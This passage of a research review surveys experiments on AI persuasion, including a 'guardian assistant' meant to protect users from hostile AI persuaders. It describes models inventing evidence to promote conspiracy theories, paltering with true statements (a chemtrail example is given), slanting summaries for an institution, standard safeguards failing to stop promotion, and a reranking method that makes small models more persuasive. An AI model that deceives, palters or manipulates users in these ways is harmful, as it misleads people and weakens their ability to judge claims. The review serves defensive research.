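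Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. The decline was clear when Claude argued for wrong answers but not statistically detectable when it argued for right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues examined cases where Claude argued for a wrong answer but the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such cases, quiz takers followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop with human persuaders.

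This is encouraging if a hostile persuader has to lie repeatedly about things its target can judge. But users who catch a guardian assistant in a mistake may also discount its good advice. The analysis can't firmly establish either point, because people who stay confident against one bad argument may be harder to persuade in general.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It was not reliably more persuasive than humans overall or when truthful, but people followed its wrong advice 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. The follow-up reused the human persuaders from the first experiment, so its comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Claude.

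### A meta-analysis that found no average difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. Their search, which ended in May 2025, found seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero (g = 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

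The average combines very different experiments. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. In seven, participants read one fixed message and could not reply. Some of the health studies measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it had changed their minds. About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies, so the near-zero average includes cases where AI did better and cases where people did.

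Hölbling and colleagues examined several features at once to work out which made the difference, and found that AI did better in conversations than in fixed messages. That fits later results, but their model estimated five effects from only 12 data points, so its estimates could easily be wrong. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 when other things were equal, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn of overfitting.

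The results also depend on the human opponent. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that compared several chatbots with a video of a human advocate arguing in favor of immigration. Every chatbot was more persuasive than the video. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to viewers, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can be more persuasive than a short advertisement, and it provides little evidence about how chatbots compare with a skilled person in conversation.

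### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of AI against skilled people, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026. British adults discussed one of ten policy proposals in a text chat, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. They rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which were among the newest models then available.

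The human persuaders were selected for skill and had good reason to try hard. Over a thousand online workers competed in a four-round tournament, and the best tenth went on to the main study. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The top prize was £1,000.

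| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters' coaching consisted of about eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Coaching raised their effect by only about a point, which could be due to chance. In the two studies with debaters and online workers, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9.

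AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than handing over savings.

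Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. There was no sign of an effect on donations after four and a half months.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs write replies of about the debaters' length and take about as long to send them.

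The slower AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller and matched that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 lower to 1.6 higher). Its conversations had as many messages as before. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much.

This result also helps explain the average of zero in the meta-analysis. When people write a fixed message of under 200 words in advance, they can take as long as they like and the AI can't write more than they do, so the AI loses most of the advantages it had in live conversation.

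A scam AI that poses as a human partner or friend in a text chat has to type at a believable speed, so it would probably lose the same advantage. A hostile persuader that is openly an AI has no such limit. A guardian assistant could try to impose one, for example by delaying a long message, splitting it into separate claims and showing the user the few that matter to the decision. None of these experiments tested this.

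### Model size, training and instructions

The largest study of what makes one AI more persuasive than another is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was around nine points.

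| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising reply, openly available models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most promising reply, companies' own models | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

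Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. This was clearest among openly available models that the researchers had trained to converse in the same way, so they differed mainly in size. Among models that companies had finished training with their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both were probably much larger.

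That newer GPT-4o also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, even though the two were thought to be the same size. The difference presumably comes from post-training, the stage in which a company adjusts how a finished model behaves. OpenAI has not published enough to show which adjustment was responsible.

For their own post-training, the researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference.

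Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, outside the control of the companies that run the largest models. A hostile persuader could be about as persuasive as the previous year's leading models without being a leading model itself, so a guardian assistant can't rely on those companies' safeguards to stop it.

Finally, the researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that have worked for human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a style of long, sympathetic conversation.

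### How much depends on the number of claims

In these experiments, an AI that made more checkable claims was usually more persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among models post-trained by the companies that developed them.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 and 2026 with people as well as AI. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, AI had no detectable advantage over the humans. Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that Claude was persuasive because it sounded certain and used words such as "completely" more often. In the later study, AI used fewer such words than the humans but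 was still more persuasive.

It is less clear that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers did not randomly assign how many claims each message made, and an instruction or a speed limit changes many things about a message at once. More claims might be more persuasive because their effects add up, because a person has more chances to meet the one that matters to them, or just because they look like a strong case.

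The experiments on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* seem to conflict with this, since shorter replies worked as well there and more specific claims did not predict a larger effect. One possible reason is that even the short replies had nearly 200 words each, about four times what the slowed AI wrote. Another is that someone who believes a conspiracy theory for one or two reasons needs an answer to those reasons, while an opinion about a policy can rest on many considerations. A guardian assistant correcting a specific false belief may therefore need fewer claims than one arguing about politics.

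### Personal information about the user

Many people have worried that AI would persuade by exploiting personal data, and early results gave this some support. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used matching messages. But someone who already agrees with a message can find it persuasive without changing their mind.

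Experiments that measured opinions before and after persuasion attempts have found less benefit from personalization. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Tailored Truths* (2025) found that an AI debater with personal information was less persuasive than one without it, although a system that combined personal information with invented statistics was the most persuasive.

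*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the most precise estimate of the gain from personalization, 0.4 points. The researchers tried giving the AI each person's starting opinion and written reasons, and training models on demographic and political data as well. No method added more than one point. An AI can also learn what someone thinks from their replies, so a profile supplied in advance may add little.

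In these experiments, the AI used short profiles of strangers to argue about public policy. The results do not show what an AI could do with years of someone's private messages, or with knowledge of a debt, an illness or a recent divorce. Such knowledge would be most useful for choosing which false story to tell, but the researchers had already assigned the position the AI had to argue for.

### Persuasion and accuracy

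The information that makes AI persuasive is often wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims and found 81% of them accurate. Professional fact-checkers validated a sample of the model's ratings. Accuracy was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

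The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one version, a large Llama model told to make up information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all the versions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and starts making inaccurate claims. If so, an honest assistant would lose little persuasiveness by leaving out false claims, though it might have fewer claims to make.

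In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were poor judges of whether a persuader's claims were accurate. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

The same problem appeared in experiments on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 US presidential election with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, stick to facts, and fit its arguments to the person's political preferences. They later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 elections there,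 and in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs.

The US conversations shifted support by only a few points, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that talking about policies worked better than talking about personality. In Massachusetts, the effects exceeded ten points, perhaps because few people had firm views on the proposal. Political advertising is usually estimated to change votes by less than one percentage point, so even a few points look large by comparison, but a small shift on a scale of support may not change anyone's vote.

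Most of the AI's statements were accurate. But in every country and with every model tested, statements supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than statements supporting left-leaning ones, even though the instructions to stick to facts were the same. So telling an assistant to be truthful is not enough to make it equally reliable on every subject. If a guardian assistant made more mistakes when defending one political side, users on that side would have good reason to distrust it.

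### Whether AI is persuasive enough to protect someone

Given these results, a guardian assistant is unlikely to fail because AI cannot argue well. In text conversations, a model from late 2025 or early 2026 argued a case better than the most skilled people the researchers could find. Even when it wrote short messages at human speed, it moved opinions by about ten points. It would probably explain the evidence against a scam at least as well as a bank employee or fact-checker could by text message.

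The human persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and a warning from a daughter or an old friend may be more persuasive than one from an AI. A user might also trust a hostile persuader they have known for months over a guardian assistant that interrupts with a list of facts.

Outperforming human persuaders also does not show that an assistant could outperform another AI. If both run on similar models, both can write 300 words in a second and cite evidence, so these abilities favor neither side. The result may then depend on things the experiments held constant, such as who speaks first, whom the user trusts and which side is free to invent documents.

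A guardian assistant also has a reason not to be as persuasive as it can. The AI's persuasiveness in these experiments came partly from making more claims than anyone could check, and people did not notice when the claims were wrong. An assistant that worked this way would train its user to give in to whichever AI produced more text. The slowed AI, which made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, kept roughly 70% of the full effect. Losing the rest seems reasonable in exchange for giving the user some chance to follow the argument.

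### Whether a stronger hostile system would be much more persuasive

The evidence for a dramatic increase is weaker. If the trend in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* continued, a model with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would add 3.2 points to an effect of 10.6, an increase of about 30%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed, but about 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate. These are large effects for a single conversation, but most people would still resist a determined attempt to reverse a strong opinion.

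Hackenburg and colleagues also did not find a meaningful difference in AI's effect between their studies from late 2025 and the one from spring 2026. But these were only half a year apart, and the researchers did not set out to measure progress. There may also be a limit to how far people will change their minds in 15 minutes, however good the arguments are.

Still, the trend with model size is not a reliable forecast of how persuasive future models will be. One ordinary update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness by more than the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation, and a later update could add even more. AI companies have released more capable models since the spring of 2026, so even the best comparison with human persuaders is already out of date. A company that trained a model specifically to persuade could also use far more data than these researchers had.

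The experiments had many participants but covered a limited range of topics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier research dealt mostly with public policy and with people in the United States and Britain. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Greater capability might help an AI only slightly in an open argument about taxes, because most people have heard the argument before, but much more in a deception that requires planning over several weeks, a consistent false identity and forged evidence.

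Repeated contact may also matter more than greater skill, because it lets a hostile persuader renew the effect before it fades. A sudden rise in how often a user talks to one adviser could therefore be a more useful warning sign for a guardian assistant than the quality of that adviser's arguments.

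## Experiments in which the same AI argues for truth or for falsehood

If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, a guardian assistant would have an advantage over a hostile persuader built on the same model. True claims usually have better evidence behind them, but a liar can invent evidence.

The most direct test comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello and colleagues, in which the same AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. The July 2026 version reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. When the AI was allowed to lie, it was usually about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths.

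### People who could move either way

If an AI debunked theories with believers and promoted them to skeptics, a gap between the two effects might come from the people instead of the arguments, because believers and skeptics differ in personality, whom they trust and much else. Using believers for both directions would create another problem, because someone whose belief starts at 90 has almost no room to rise.

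Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give their reasons for believing and doubting it. A separate AI model checked that the answers sounded uncertain, and the analysis kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The two groups therefore discussed similar theories and started with similar levels of belief, which could rise or fall.

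A model with web search rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The participants were also chosen because they were unsure, and unsure people are probably easier to persuade than people with firm views. The experiments therefore do not show how well an AI could change a convinced skeptic's mind.

The experiments also had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, because such conversations had hardly changed ratings in earlier experiments. Random assignment therefore gives a reliable estimate of the final gap between the groups, but not of how much the AI raised belief in one group and lowered it in the other. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, the AI raised it by one point more than measured when promoting theories and lowered it by one point less than measured when debunking them.

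### Promotion and debunking with GPT-4o

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants could send it up to ten messages. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, and the other two used the standard model. The model had explicit permission to lie and invent evidence in the first two experiments, and instructions to be truthful in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
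|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first experiment, promotion moved belief 1.5 points more than debunking did (confidence interval for the difference, −1.0 to 4.0). In the second, it moved belief 1.0 point less (−3.6 to 1.7, where negative values mean promotion moved belief less). Neither difference is statistically significant, and an advantage of much more than four points for either side would be hard to reconcile with the data.

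OpenAI's safeguards made no obvious difference. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, the standard model tried to persuade people of it in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, participants' belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also rose after the AI promoted a theory and fell after it debunked one. Convincing someone of one conspiracy theory may therefore strengthen their belief in others, which would make the damage harder to correct.

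An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the three GPT-4o experiments, found in all three that debunking worked less well, relative to promotion, on people who tended to believe conspiracy theories in general. These people are presumably among those a guardian assistant would most need to reach.

### Telling the AI to be truthful

In the third experiment, the instructions required the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. This reduced the effect of promotion to a 4.6-point increase in belief, less than half the increase in the second experiment. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not statistically different from its effects in the other two experiments.

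With the instruction, the share of false claims in promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model could evidently tell, to some extent, which claims were false, so it could have avoided many of its earlier falsehoods.

The earlier version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly, helps explain the drop in persuasiveness. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote the theory, the truth-constrained model did not really argue for it. It often started out in favor, brought up accurate information and ended by arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Belief rose by 4.8 points on average across the whole group, so it must have risen by about eight points in the other conversations.

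Nearly half of the constraint's effect came from conversations in which the model failed to stay on its assigned side. When it did stay on that side, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as the standard model with permission to lie. Costello and colleagues also compared promotion with debunking using only theories that the model was willing to argue both for and against. Promotion was then 3.2 points weaker (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), a modest advantage for the truth.

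In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by contrast, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The results may differ because most political questions have true evidence on both sides, so a persuader has little need to invent any, while someone promoting a false conspiracy theory will soon run short of true evidence.

### A model that refused

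The fourth experiment tested four leading models, with their standard safeguards, on the remaining 1,272 participants. Three of the models promoted conspiracy theories effectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every time, and the people it was supposed to persuade of a theory ended up believing that theory less.

GPT-5.2's refusals are better evidence for safeguards than the GPT-4o results, because they show that a capable model can refuse such requests without special instructions from the user. However, famous conspiracy theories are easy to recognize. If a model is asked to convince a woman that her brother is stealing from her, it can't tell whether the accusation is false, because some brothers do steal and it has no way to check. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 would refuse that request too.

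If one model refused, a hostile operator could also switch to one of the other three. The victim's safety therefore depends less on the policy of the most cautious company than on that of the least cautious company whose model is good enough.

### Misleading with true statements

The truth-constrained model could still raise belief in false theories partly because true statements can mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information. The paper's experiments found that paltering is common in negotiations.

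For example, an AI trying to convince someone that the government is secretly spraying chemicals from airliners could point out that the US Navy released bacteria off San Francisco in 1950 to study a biological attack, and that aircraft sometimes spray silver iodide into clouds to make rain. Both statements are true. Together they suggest that the white trails behind airliners might be part of a similar program, especially if the AI doesn't mention that the trails are mostly ice formed from water vapor in the exhaust.

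A fact-checker reviewing these two statements separately would pass both. The conclusion is false, but the AI can leave the listener to draw it.

The automated fact-check in the third experiment broke each conversation into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Conversations promoting a falsehood averaged 85.6, and those debunking it averaged 89.9. A guardian assistant that judged advisers by the accuracy of their claims could easily miss whether they were leading someone toward a falsehood or away from it.

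Accurate conversations promoting a theory also raised belief in the other experiments. According to the earlier version of the paper, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised it by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The model was not randomly assigned to be accurate in particular conversations, so there may have been more true evidence for some of these theories. But the model clearly did not need to make many false claims to raise belief.

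Models also slant true information when nobody asks them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 versions of language models on 160 invented decisions, such as whether to take up a financial product, each with three facts in favor and three against. The models summarized the facts for the person making the decision, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers.

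The models left almost nothing out. With the institution's goal, they still included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones. What changed was the presentation:

- **Order:** A favorable fact became about 11 percentage points more likely to appear before an unfavorable one.
- **Wording:** The language shifted toward the goal in all 12 versions. In one example, a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

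The shift was largest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently more neutral. These scores measure the text the models wrote, not how many people would have chosen differently.

Giannouris and colleagues could detect the slant because they had a complete list of the facts and a neutral summary by the same model. A guardian assistant could similarly write its own neutral summary of an offer and compare it with the adviser's, which would help it detect slanted order and wording. The comparison would not reveal a fact that the adviser withheld and the assistant could not find elsewhere, such as a lawsuit against the fund the adviser is selling.

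### Signs of an advantage for the truth

In the first experiment, debunking lowered average belief about as much as promotion raised it, but debunking produced more large shifts. It moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often produced a small increase, as if people had decided there might be something to the theory. Debunking led a smaller number of people to abandon their theory more completely.

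Part of this difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who starts above 60 cannot rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 cannot fall by 40. Starting ratings averaged 55, so more participants probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. The pattern is a reason to study large shifts more carefully, but not yet strong evidence that the truth produces them.

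The results were clearer for what people would write in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts after their conversations. Debunking had a large positive effect on the posts, while promotion had little effect. This may be because people are more careful with a claim when their reputation depends on it, so a theory they half believe might change their private rating without appearing in a post.

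If the same happened outside an experiment, the falsehoods an AI planted would spread less than its corrections. That would be good for public debate, but it would not protect an individual from private harm, because a person can transfer money to a fraudster without telling anyone.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, using questions with known answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. On the last question, where the AI always disagreed with the student, it persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically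 significant.

Students had been unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%. After the conversation, their average confidence was 76%, but their accuracy had gone from 51% to 47%.

In all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that arguments for the truth were more persuasive than arguments for falsehoods only when people were already confident in their first answer. This makes sense because someone who knows a subject well can compare the argument with what they already know. The finding also suggests that people are least able to tell good arguments from bad ones on the subjects where they most need advice.

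### The AI that people preferred

Participants in the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues liked the AI that misled them better than the one that corrected them. In the first, they rated the quality of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also felt that it gave them more new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased.

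According to one sentence about the experiments' pooled data, the debunking AI received the better ratings. This contradicts the paper's abstract and the averages from the first two experiments, so the pooled result is unsafe to use until the researchers clear up the discrepancy.

Participants may have preferred the promoting AI for ordinary reasons. They had chosen a theory they half believed, so the promoting AI agreed with their suspicions while the debunking AI had to challenge them. Most people have also heard the official account of a famous event, so a debunker has less to say that sounds new.

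In the first experiment, the conversations also raised trust in AI generally, and slightly more when the AI promoted a false belief (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than when it debunked one (0.37 points). A hostile persuader could therefore gain a little trust in the same conversation in which it deceives someone.

This is a problem for anyone who judges a guardian assistant by how much its users like it. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with selectively true statements. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. An assistant trained to please might therefore become worse at delivering unwelcome corrections and more likely to mislead people.

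Experience with an adviser can correct misplaced trust, but only if people find out when the adviser was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A guardian assistant could supply some of this feedback by recording an adviser's claims and telling the user whether they proved true. This would work for a promised delivery date, but not for a pension investment whose result will not be known for twenty years.

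Even with feedback, the students could not tell why the AI had been wrong. When an AI had given only wrong answers in the first four conversations, they rated it about equally likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). A user who mistakes a hostile persuader's false claims for honest errors may well keep listening to it.

### Taking a planted belief back

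The most hopeful result for correcting false beliefs comes from what happened after the conversations in which the AI argued for falsehoods. Costello and colleagues had a duty to correct those falsehoods, so they told participants that the AI might have misled them and checked that they understood. Participants then talked with a second AI instructed to rebut the false claims in detail.

The paper illustrates this with one person who was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the person's confidence rose to 99%. After the correction, it fell to 10%.

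The average changes were smaller but in the same direction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the deception. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below the starting level. In the fourth experiment, people from the debunking conversations also received a correction, and their belief in the theory remained lower afterward.

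Ending below the starting level may not mean that the correction fully undid the deception. Participants who talked only with the debunking AI ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. Those who were deceived and then corrected therefore still believed the theory more than this group did, by about six points in the first experiment and ten in the second. Some of the deception's effect may have remained, or the correcting AI may have argued less against the theory as a whole because it had to deal with particular false claims.

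The size of the correction's effect is also uncertain. Participants had just read that the AI might have deceived them, so some may have overstated how much their beliefs changed to please the researchers. There was also no comparison group without a correction, so it is unclear how much of the new belief would have faded anyway.

A guardian assistant would rarely work under such good conditions. The correction came within minutes, before participants had repeated the claims to friends, spent money or found other reasons to believe them. The wardens described at the start tried to respond this quickly, which an assistant could do if it was already watching the conversation, but not if the user consulted it a month later.

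The researchers announced that the AI had misled people. They knew this because they had set up the deception, and they had no reason to lie about it. An assistant would usually only suspect deception, and it would be one adviser accusing another.

The correcting AI also had the whole conversation and the deceiver's instructions. A user might let an assistant read the conversation, but the assistant would not see the opponent's instructions, so it would have to infer the opponent's goal from the conversation.

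Finally, the deceiver was absent during the correction. Nobody told participants that the correction was part of the cover-up, offered new evidence for the false claim, or asked why they were letting a second machine change their mind. A fraudster who had spent weeks gaining someone's trust would have good reason to do all three.

### A constraint that binds only one side

Debunking was about as effective with a truth constraint as without one, so the developer of a guardian assistant can add the constraint with little loss of effectiveness. If the assistant never lies, opponents also have no lies to expose. The constraint would not stop the assistant from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, so it would also need instructions to mention inconvenient facts and say how uncertain it is.

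A truth constraint applies only to the model that receives it, and a hostile operator would leave it out. AI companies could build similar restrictions into the models they host, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.2, but three of the four leading models in the last experiment still promoted conspiracy theories. Operators can also run openly available models themselves.

In separate conversations, an honest GPT-4o lowered belief by about 11 points and a dishonest one raised it by 12 to 14. These results don't show what would happen if both talked to the same person, because each had the user's whole attention and neither had to answer the other.

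An assistant may still be able to counter a dishonest opponent to some extent. The web-searching model that checked the claims in the first two experiments found about three false ones in an average promoting conversation. A guardian assistant with the same kind of tool could point these out and show the user the sources. If the opponent responded by sticking to true statements, it would be working under something like a truth constraint, and promotion under that constraint was about a third weaker even when the model stayed on its assigned side. Checking claims this way would help most when they concern public events. It would be much less useful against an opponent lying about its own identity, its intentions or a document that nobody else has seen.

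## Tests of protection while a deceptive AI is talking to the user

A guardian assistant would often be advising a user who is also talking to a hostile persuader, and the result would depend on what people do when two advisers disagree. Economists studied that problem decades before today's AI chatbots existed.

### When competing advisers bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) started with a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who does not. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of a claim that food contains "not more than 30% fat". If the buyer always assumes the worst that a claim allows (here, exactly 30%), the buyer can be as well informed as if the seller had disclosed everything.

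Suppose a fund charges an annual fee of 1%, 2% or 3%, and the broker says only that the fee is at most 3%. A skeptical client assumes 3%. A broker whose fund charges 1% or 2% therefore gains by giving the exact figure. Only a broker whose fund charges 3% has no reason to be exact, so the client can infer from a vague answer that the fee is 3%.

Most people are not that suspicious, and they may not know which way an adviser leans. Competition between advisers can make up for some of this. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Milgrom and Roberts also showed that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants the listener to know it. A guardian assistant could be that adviser when an investment is bad, and the broker would be when it is good. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) covers the case in which one adviser's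 gain is always the other's loss. If either adviser can reveal everything, neither can do better on average than it would with a fully informed listener.

These results hold only if nobody can fake the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts assume that advisers can leave things out but cannot lie, and that assumption fails for a hostile persuader that can forge a bank statement.

The honest adviser also needs access to the right evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that can each publish results only for their own drug. If both publish, each sells to 34% of customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that publishes alone drops to 20%, because its drug will probably turn out to be weak, while its rival gets 40%. Neither publishes, so competition leaves customers knowing less than they would if the companies cooperated. If each company could publish results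 for the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing course alone. Similarly, a guardian assistant is of little use if only the adviser making an offer has the evidence about it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out another with useless messages. This assumption poorly describes a conversation with an AI that can write 300 words almost instantly.

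### An invented example of repeated contact

The listeners in these theories never forget anything, whereas real users do, and a hostile persuader can come back. Suppose that each hostile conversation adds 12 belief points, each correction removes 15, and half of any shift survives to the next week. The shift from the starting belief then follows a simple rule:

shift this week = 0.5 × shift last week + 12 × hostile conversations − 15 × corrections

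With one hostile conversation and one correction per week, the shift is −3 after the first week, −4.5 after the second and −5.25 after the third, and it settles at −6. With three hostile conversations and one correction per week, the shift is +21, +31.5 and +36.75 after the same three weeks, and it settles at +42. Someone who started at 50 would end up at 44 in the first case and 92 in the second, although in both cases a single correction has a stronger effect than a single hostile conversation.

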